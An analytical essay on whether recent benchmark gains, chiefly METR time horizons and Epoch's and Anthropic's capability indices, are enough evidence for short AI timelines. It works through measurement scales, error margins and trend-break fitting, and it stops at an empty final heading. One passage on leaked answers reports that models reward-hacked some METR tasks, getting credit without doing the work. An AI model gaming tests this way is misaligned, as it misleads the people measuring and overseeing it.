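# Whether a few months of benchmark gains are enough evidence for short AI timelines

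## The argument from recent test scores to an early date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution and quote the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. Short timelines put that date within a few years. Part of the case for them rests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. When it rises fast for a few months, many people conclude that AI able to replace top experts is only a few years off.

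The forecast date depends a good deal on which level of AI the forecaster means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones. Its Automated Coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Its Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The choice of milestone can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review discusses, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and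 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, is a clear example of the inference from scores to dates. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR originally estimated that the frontier horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Shortly before the post appeared, METR re-estimated its measurements on a revised set of tasks. The post inferred from the new data that the horizon was doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year, and called that pace "suggestive of short (median 3-year) timelines to AGI".

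A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, so small differences in d become larger differences in annual growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the release behind the post, gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Those come to about sevenfold and seventeenfold growth a year, and "tenfold" falls between the two. Over the whole period from 2019, the estimate stayed at 196 days.

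The post argues that the faster pace means at least one of three things must be true: the pace is temporary, AGI is on track for the late 2020s, or METR's benchmark and Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, could saturate (the best models could come close to the ceiling) without AGI following. The writer's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The writer thought companies had made the fast gains by scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep scaling it so quickly for much more than a year. That guess was still open to doubt in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, found that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

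A footnote to the post projects that, if the pace holds, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months, which the writer thinks is probably enough to double the speed of research inside AI companies. Faster research would then make horizons grow even faster, and models would reach and then pass broadly human level in 2028–2029. The six-month figure is roughly consistent with METR's new estimates, in which Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Doubling every 3.5 months for 26 months multiplies that by about 170, giving some 900 hours, or five and a half months of work at 167 hours a month. Doubling every seven months, the old pace, would give about 70 hours, or just under two working weeks.

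The post is more cautious than many people who use the chart. In an essay on METR's first version of the chart in 2025, Todd called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines, though he also listed objections. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that by April 2026, techno-optimists were citing the chart as proof that AGI was close, people worried about AI safety were citing it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives were changing strategy in the belief that AI might replace whole departments, though the chart plots none of these things.

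### How METR gets a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which starts by measuring how long tasks take people. The team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script), and others took most of an hour (writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another) or a full working day (making a trading simulator run much faster). The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

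The models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and the team marked every attempt a success or a failure. Longer tasks defeat models more often, so for each model the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks lengthen:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p is σ(0), or one half.

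An invented model makes this concrete. Suppose it gets ten attempts at each of six task lengths:

| Human time for the task | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 8 |
| 1 hour | 7 |
| 2 hours | 5 |
| 4 hours | 3 |
| 8 hours | 2 |

The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at almost exactly two hours, which is the model's time horizon. It crosses 80% at about half an hour, which is the relevant horizon for anyone who needs the work to succeed that often. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

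METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, uses the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% rate also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved around a third, always failed around a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

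As the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points, which run from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On this line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitting the individual curves doesn't involve release dates, so the method doesn't force the growth to be exponential.

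### Level, slope and change of slope

People who say that recent scores show "fast progress" may mean any of three things. Suppose the frontier horizon was one hour in January, two hours in August and four hours the following March, and a new model then reached eight hours in mid-June. First, the level has risen, since no earlier model managed tasks that long. Second, the slope since March is steep, at 3.5 months per doubling. Third, the slope has become steeper, since each earlier doubling took seven months.

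A claim about the level needs one good measurement, a claim about the slope needs at least two, and a claim that the slope has changed needs at least three. Errors in any of these measurements affect the result. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put the usual error on a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. With an error of that size, the eight-hour model in the example could really be a four-hour model, which would mean no progress since March, or a sixteen-hour model, which would mean the frontier had doubled twice in 3.5 months.

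The long-run slope is more reliable than this suggests, because many errors affect all the models alike. If METR's tasks happen to be easy for AI, every horizon comes out too long by the same factor, which shifts the whole line upward without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. For this reason, Fox advises policymakers in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* to watch the slope more than the current point.

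Estimates of a change in slope are less protected from these shared errors. The errors cancel only if they are the same size for short and long tasks, and recent models' scores depend on the long ones. For most of METR's longer tasks, human completion times are estimated rather than measured. METR acknowledges that if those estimates are biased in one direction, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, even if the long-run trend is about right.

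A forecast revision by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, depends partly on a higher measured level and partly on a faster trend continuing. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the frontier time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, when the best model's was about five. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the year-end guess to over 100. Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, 12 hours in February becomes 32 by December, which exceeds the January median, so the new level alone supports part of the revision. Getting from 12 to 100 in ten months takes a doubling every 3.3 months, so the rest depends on the faster trend continuing. The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not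 take the estimate literally and relied more on the model having solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time.

### When evidence is enough

An observation is evidence for short timelines if it is more probable when they are right than when they are wrong. Even a small difference in probability counts, and an observation can be evidence against short timelines in the same way. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled the case for expecting very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then, but that had not happened. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and judged progress only somewhat faster than before. Whether those months were disappointing or impressive therefore depends on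 whether one had expected an explosion or the old trend.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards. Someone who gives AGI within three years a 10% chance has prior odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise that 10% to 25%, and evidence with a ratio of 20, which is strong by most standards, would raise it to 69%. Reaching 90% would take a ratio of 81.

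Whether the evidence is enough therefore depends on how likely the reader already thought an early date was. Someone who gave it a 40% chance needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 to reach even odds. That person may sincerely feel that three months of good benchmark results settled the matter, even though most of their confidence came from other beliefs. An argument between people who disagree requires a more demanding standard, under which the scores are enough only if they would make a doubtful person confident in an early date without much help from anything else.

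### The five premises

To do that much, the argument has to get from a stretch of rising scores to a date, and it needs five premises on the way:

1. The scale can show speed. Equal steps up the chart must stand for roughly equal gains in ability. Otherwise a steeper line may only mean that models have reached a stretch where the steps are easy.
2. The change of pace is real. Recent models must sit above the old trend because progress sped up, and not through noise, a fortunate cluster of releases or a new mix of tasks.
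3. The cause of the change will last, at least until the milestone arrives. The "tenfold" post doubts this one itself.
4. The gains carry over to the work that matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Running a research programme is mostly not like that.
5. At that pace, the remaining distance is short. A speed gives an arrival time only once someone has said where the finish is. The post's answer is a six-month horizon. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work as their marker, and were careful to call it a marker for software tasks.

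The post's three options cover most of these worries. The option that benchmarks saturate without AGI combines the worries about scale, carry-over and distance, and the option that the pace is temporary is the worry about lasting causes. The three options leave out the possibility that the acceleration is partly an artifact of the tasks METR chose. The post responds to that possibility separately, by pointing out that Epoch's index also sped up in early 2024.

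The recent gains are enough evidence only if all five premises hold, because each fills a gap the others leave. Even a real and lasting acceleration on a test gives no date for automated research if the test has little to do with research. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should also give all five together only about a 33% chance. At 90% each, the figure is 59%, which is still too low for confidence, and 90% is generous for some of them.

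The conclusion can still be true if a premise fails, so the argument's 33% probability is not the probability of short timelines. Some arguments for an early date don't need every premise. Todd extended the six-year trend at its ordinary rate, without assuming any change of pace, and projected that AI would handle multi-week software tasks by late 2028. Cole Wyeth criticized this kind of reasoning in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post aimed mainly at the scenario *AI 2027* and its reception on the forum LessWrong. Wyeth argued that straight lines on graphs do not justify dates before 2030, but added a note to the post in 2026 conceding error.

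Four months at double the usual pace deliver eight months' worth of ordinary progress, so even if the old pace then returns, every later point on the trend arrives four months earlier. The post similarly calculates that two years at the faster rate, 2024 and 2025, leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, a head start of about two years. A few months of faster progress can therefore bring AGI forward by years only if the faster pace continues.

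## Whether benchmark scores are on a scale that can show speed

A chart of test scores over time can show the speed of progress only if equal increases in score represent equal progress. Temperature scales have this property, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks usually lack it. A student who gets 80% in algebra is probably better at algebra than one who gets 40%, but it would be odd to call the first student twice as good. The marks rank the students, but the size of the gap depends on which questions the examiner chose.

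Critics of AI progress charts argue that most benchmarks are like the exam. Suppose a benchmark has 300 mathematics problems, and a new model solves 60 more of them than the last model did. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the new model is much better at mathematics in general or has learned a single technique that all 60 problems need. If it learned a single technique, the jump is large only because the designers happened to include so many problems that need it.

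Measuring in hours instead of percentages doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide what counts as an equal step. Here are METR's revised horizons for three models released in 2025, with the gains worked out in two ways:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April | 121 minutes | | |
| GPT-5 | August | 214 minutes | 93 | 0.82 |
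| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 320 minutes | 106 | 0.58 |

The releases were almost evenly spaced, 113 and then 109 days apart. Progress sped up when measured in minutes but slowed down when measured in doublings, from one doubling every 137 days to one every 188. The measurement errors are too large for either change to mean much, but the two measures could disagree in the same way even if the measurements were perfect.

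Most people who use METR's chart measure progress in doublings, with good reason. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.5. If minutes were the right unit of ability, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. Counting in doublings avoids that conclusion, but it is still a choice, and it treats the step from one second to two seconds as equal to the step from one month to two months.

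### Epoch's index, floors and ceilings

The most developed attempt to build a better scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI based on work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

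expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's ability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve is the same S-shape that METR uses, with C in place of the logarithm of the horizon and D in place of the logarithm of the task's length.

The formula makes it easy to see what floors and ceilings do. Take three models with ECIs of 140, 150 and 160, so that the steps between them are equal, and give them an easy and a hard benchmark, each with a slope of 0.21:

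| Model's ECI | Score on the easy benchmark (difficulty 140) | Score on the hard benchmark (difficulty 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 1% |
| 150 | 89% | 11% |
| 160 | 99% | 50% |

Progress seems to be slowing down on the easy benchmark and speeding up on the hard one. Ho and colleagues point out that scores on real benchmarks don't always range from 0% to 100%, because guessing alone gives about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

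Averaging across popular benchmarks doesn't remove this distortion. Researchers drop a benchmark when the best models approach the maximum score, and replace it with one on which those models score close to zero. The popular benchmarks at any moment therefore tend to be the ones on which scores are about to rise steeply.

How long a score takes to climb depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual problems and has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). At that pace,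 ARC-AGI separates frontier models well for about eleven months and WeirdML for two and a half years. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year, a pace at which ARC-AGI would have lasted more than two years. Benchmarks therefore stop separating frontier models sooner when progress is fast, and anyone tracking that progress has to keep moving to new ones.

### Linking benchmarks and fixing the units

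ECI handles these moves by using models that have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose an early model took only an old benchmark and scored 27%, while a late model took only a new benchmark and scored 73%. A third model took both and scored 73% on the old one and 27% on the new. If both slopes are 0.1, a model that scores 73% is 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is 10 points below it. The third model is thus 10 points above the old benchmark and 10 below the new one, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. The late model is 40 points above the early one, because the early model is 10 points below the old benchmark, the new benchmark is 20 points above the old one, and the late model is 10 points above the new one.

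The comparison depends on the scores of the model in the middle. Suppose poor software held it back on the new benchmark and it should have scored 38%. The new benchmark would then be only 15 points harder than the old one, and the late model's lead would shrink to 35 points. In practice many models link the benchmarks, but the data are sparse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

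The benchmark scores do not determine the size of a point or the position of zero on the ability scale. Adding 50 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 instead. Because the position of zero is arbitrary, an ECI of 150 does not mean 50% more ability than an ECI of 100.

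Whether equal differences in ECI are equal steps in ability is more contentious. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The critics reply that this follows from the assumed S-curve. METR's version of the formula shows why, since one can write it in two ways:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

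Both expressions give the same chance of success for every model and every task, so no test result could favour one over the other. A reader of the first will naturally measure ability by log h, which has risen in roughly a straight line, while a reader of the second will use h, which has grown exponentially. One can likewise stretch ECI's scale in any way that keeps the models in order, redraw the curves to match, and predict exactly the same scores. Epoch's scale differs from the alternatives only in that every benchmark's curve is logistic on it, and real benchmarks follow that shape only roughly.

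The choice of curve hardly matters over several years, because any reasonable curve gives much the same long-run trend. It matters more for the gaps between neighbouring models, which an argument from a few months of scores depends on. Uncertainty in the scores is also largest for the highest-scoring models. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, a frontier model of November 2025, an ECI of 154 with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The width of that interval is equal to about six months of progress at 14 points a year.

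A model's score also depends on the mix of benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on math benchmarks, than their general ECI would predict. They would rank higher on an index with more software benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with no change in the models.

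### Anthropic's index and other scales for 2026

Anthropic first published its own version of the index, AECI, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. AECI uses Epoch's method, but its data include Anthropic's internal benchmarks. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says the data cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with only a sparse link to public results. Using more benchmarks should make the estimates steadier, and keeping the internal ones private stops outsiders from training on them, though it also stops outsiders from checking them. Anthropic released the scores only as a plot, so a statistical consultant had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Because the benchmarks differ, a model with an AECI of 150 is not necessarily as capable as one with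 an ECI of 150.

METR staff later worked with the underlying data, and their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the drop could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would be a fault in the scale, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

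Pretraining loss, a quite different scale, shows a far larger speedup. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the reinforcement learning that turns it into a useful assistant. It doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, though it does depend on the choice of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used figures that OpenAI published for its own models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

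Loss does not capture every gain in capability, however. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage at all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Progress in 2026 was 1.4, 1.9 or seven times faster than before, depending on the scale. These figures differ partly because they cover different companies and periods, but converting a sevenfold change in loss into a multiple of ability requires a theory of how the two are related.

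### What happened when METR revised its tasks

Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revision of January 2026, is a rare case in which the test changed while the models stayed the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to different testing software, which had a smaller effect. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from about 4.6-fold to about sevenfold.

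The line became steeper because METR's estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. METR cut its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. The two models are four doublings apart on the old tasks and almost six on the new ones. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 did not change, but this was only a partial test because METR had kept the old values for the earliest models.

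METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. The new figure falls within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in the two versions were the same.

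The revision also changed the size of the apparent speed-up, which was already present on the old tasks. The doubling time there was 109 days for models since 2024, compared with 165 days since 2023 and 196 days overall. On the new tasks, the doubling time for models since 2024 is 89 days. Either version supports the claim that horizons have been growing faster than they used to, but a forecaster who needs the exact rate has to decide which tasks to trust.

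### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs both shorter and longer tasks. When the best models solve most of the longest tasks, the tester has to extend the fitted curve beyond the lengths tested.

If a model's success rate declines as gently as that of the invented model in the previous section (β = 1), its horizon equals the task length multiplied by the odds of success. Suppose the longest tasks take people eight hours, and there are 20 of them. A model that solves 10 has even odds and a horizon of eight hours, while one that solves 13 has a horizon of about 15 hours. A model that solves 15 has odds of 3 to 1 and a horizon of 24 hours, while one that solves 18 has odds of 9 to 1 and a horizon of 72 hours. Three extra successes nearly double the horizon in the middle of the range, but triple it near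 the top. With so few tasks, three successes could easily be luck.

METR's intervals have this lopsided shape. Under version 1.0, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. Version 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced that to 2.3 times. The next model, Opus 4.6, was capable enough that the upper bound rose again, to 66 hours, about five and a half times the estimate of 12. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks. A few months of recent scores will nearly always come from this part of the scale, because the newest models are the ones for which the tasks are too easy.

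### An audit of the evidence

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asked whether the public record can support forecasts that give dates. Costa had set out to build such a forecast but found the data insufficient without strong extra assumptions. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 (27 closed and 35 with openly available weights), 12 benchmark versions, and 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections.

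Some forecasters project ability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. They need measures of both for the same systems, and Costa found both for only seven of 62. All 35 open systems had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Twenty-six closed systems had horizons, but 19 of those lacked compute estimates, including every 2026 release in the sample. The gaps reflect company secrecy, so forecasters can't treat them as random.

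The links between versions of a benchmark were also uncertain. For seven models that METR measured under both versions, Costa estimated that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 on the new, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Such stretching changes how fast progress appears to be. For six models tested on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the amount of stretching depended on the units. A step on the old test matched a step of about the same size on the new one in log-odds, but a step 1.3 times as large in plain percentages. With so few shared models, Costa could reliably detect only distortions of around 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 to 31 models.

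The evidence also came from few independent sources. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73%. Costa calculated that this was equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks favour a certain kind of model, all 52 measurements share that bias.

These findings count against short timelines to different degrees. The shortage of joint records makes a forecast based on compute unworkable, but it doesn't affect METR's chart, which plots horizons against release dates rather than compute. The 73% partly reflects how Costa chose the sample, which has 62 benchmark results, compared with 1,324 in Ho and colleagues' sample. The uncertainty about linking is the most serious problem for the argument from recent scores, because every long-running series has to move from old tests to new ones, and a 20% distortion where they join could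 look like a modest acceleration.

### Leaked answers and training for the test

Benchmark scores can rise without a gain in ability. One cause is contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Another is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it. Costa's event log includes findings of both, alongside corrections to well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench and MMLU. METR found that some of the tasks it changed or removed for version 1.1 of its own suite had been easy to reward-hack.

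Contamination probably increases over time, because a benchmark's questions spread across the internet after its release and developers collect training data from the internet. Later models can therefore score higher than earlier ones without being more capable, which makes progress look faster than it is. A constant amount of contamination would raise every score without changing the apparent speed.

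Tuning is harder to detect because it doesn't require cheating. A model trained heavily on programming tasks really does get better at them, but it may improve much less at everything else. Epoch AI admits that ECI can overrate models whose developers have optimised them for certain benchmarks. It guards against selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but a model tuned to a type of task will do well on that type whoever runs the test.

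The clearest evidence that this affects measured speed comes from the analysis Epoch AI published in April 2026. It looked for acceleration on four scales: ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. Progress accelerated on the first three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that the results may differ because developers have not focused reinforcement learning on that setting. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace.

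### The case for trusting the scales anyway

Defenders of time horizons are right that hours, unlike benchmark points, are a natural unit for the length of a task. An hour is always the same length, zero hours means zero, and employers pay for work by the hour. But equal increases in a model's time horizon aren't necessarily equal improvements in the model. Centimetres are a natural unit for the height of a jump, too, but that doesn't make improving from 2.30 to 2.40 metres equal to improving from 1.30 to 1.40. Task lengths also depend on who does the work. METR found that its own engineers were roughly ten times faster than outside professionals at tasks from METR's codebase, so a task takes two hours only for a certain kind of worker.

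A forecaster can accept all this and still use the chart. Forecasting a horizon requires only that the series has been regular on a logarithmic scale and that the milestone has a place on that scale, whether or not the logarithm of the horizon is a true measure of ability. The data support the first condition, since horizons stayed close to a straight line on that scale between 2019 and 2025. Measurements can therefore support or refute the claim that the length of task models can do is doubling faster than before, but none of these scales can support the further claim that AI is becoming more capable at twice the old rate.

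The better defence is that many measurements rise together. Ho and colleagues could predict METR's horizons from their index with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the index accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's 131 for models since 2023. Both measures also sped up in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in ECI to April and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October. If each scale had its own arbitrary distortions, there would be no reason for the accelerations to fall so close together.

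Critics answer that the distortions may have a common source. Researchers produced many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning at about the time that companies began training models for those skills. METR's suite also shifts from single steps that take seconds to projects that take hours, and models moved from the first kind of task to the second in the same period. If the newer tests separate models more sharply than the old ones, steady progress would look like acceleration on both scales at once. ECI's fitted slopes should correct for this, but only to the extent that the assumed S-curve is right. On this view, WeirdML's trend stayed straight because its tasks did not change, whereas Epoch suggested the reason was that developers had not trained for them.

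Both accounts fit the 2024 data, and each probably explains part of it. The agreement between ECI and METR is better evidence of a real speed-up in programming and mathematics than either series alone, but weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. A benchmark outside those fields would help to distinguish the explanations if it kept the same tasks and had enough range to cover several years of models. Epoch was still looking for such benchmarks in April 2026.

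## Whether a few months of scores can show a change of pace

Even on a perfect scale, it is hard to tell a change of pace from luck in a few months of scores, because three or four months usually bring only two or three models that set a new record.

Some regression arithmetic shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose the frontier horizon really doubles every 131 days, or 4.3 months. If the usual factor-of-two error on a single horizon is a 95% margin, and the errors on different models are independent, the 95% margin on the slope in doublings per month is:

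margin = 1 / √S

S is the sum of the squared distances, in months, between each release date and the average release date. The margin shrinks quickly as the window grows:

| Frontier models | Window | Doubling times within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3, two months apart | 4 months | from 1.7 months to no growth at all |
| 5, three months apart | 12 months | 3.0 to 7.9 months |
| 13, three months apart | 36 months | 3.9 to 4.8 months |

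A longer window contains more models, and an error of a given size also tilts a long line less than a short one.

Detecting a change of pace is harder, because the slopes before and after the change both have a margin of error. If the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.5 after three years of quarterly releases, it would take about another year of quarterly releases for the difference to exceed the combined margin. With a new frontier model every month, it would take about eight months. Both estimates would be longer if they included the real scatter of models around the trend, but shorter if they accounted for errors that affect neighbouring models alike and cancel out.

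METR's newest measurements are also less precise than assumed in the table. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with a horizon of about six hours. Eight hours would mean that the longest horizon was doubling every 4.8 months, close to the ordinary pace, while 20 would mean it was doubling every five weeks. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artifact.

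### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The same difficulties arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, the document that describes its tests, Anthropic plotted the AECI scores of its own models over time. It kept only the models that had set a new record, chose one of them as a breakpoint, fitted a line to the scores on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, with the break at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3, and the two ends of that range came from neighbouring models:

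| Break set at | AECI points a year before | AECI points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slope before the break is almost the same for both choices of break, so nearly all of the difference comes from the few models after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line depends on a single new model, released 61 days afterwards. An error of one point in that model's score changes the slope by six points a year. With the break at Opus 4.5, the later line covers 134 days, and the same error changes the slope by less than three points a year.

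Small choices like these change a forecast a lot. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubling every 131 days, and its growth then sped up by the same factor as the index. By December, the horizon would reach about 240 hours with the lower ratio and almost 12,000 hours, or about six years of work, with the higher one.

The Mythos Preview score was unusually uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for the model, so few could measure its ability precisely. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the resulting error bars as quite large. It named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

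Anthropic argued that a real departure should be visible even with so few points, because the earlier trend had been so steady. That is reasonable, since a model that scores well above a steady trend stands out. But the score could be a one-off jump or the first point on a steeper line, and only later models' scores can show which. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

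Choosing the break after seeing the data also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each release has a one-in-twenty chance of landing far above the line by luck, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of eight releases will. People are likely to announce a trend break when that happens and to stay quiet the rest of the time. Anthropic tried to guard against this by refitting the index as it would have looked on each earlier release date, to check whether every new model had seemed like a break at the time. It concluded that the line had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and the method.

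### Opus 4.7 and the comparison with other companies

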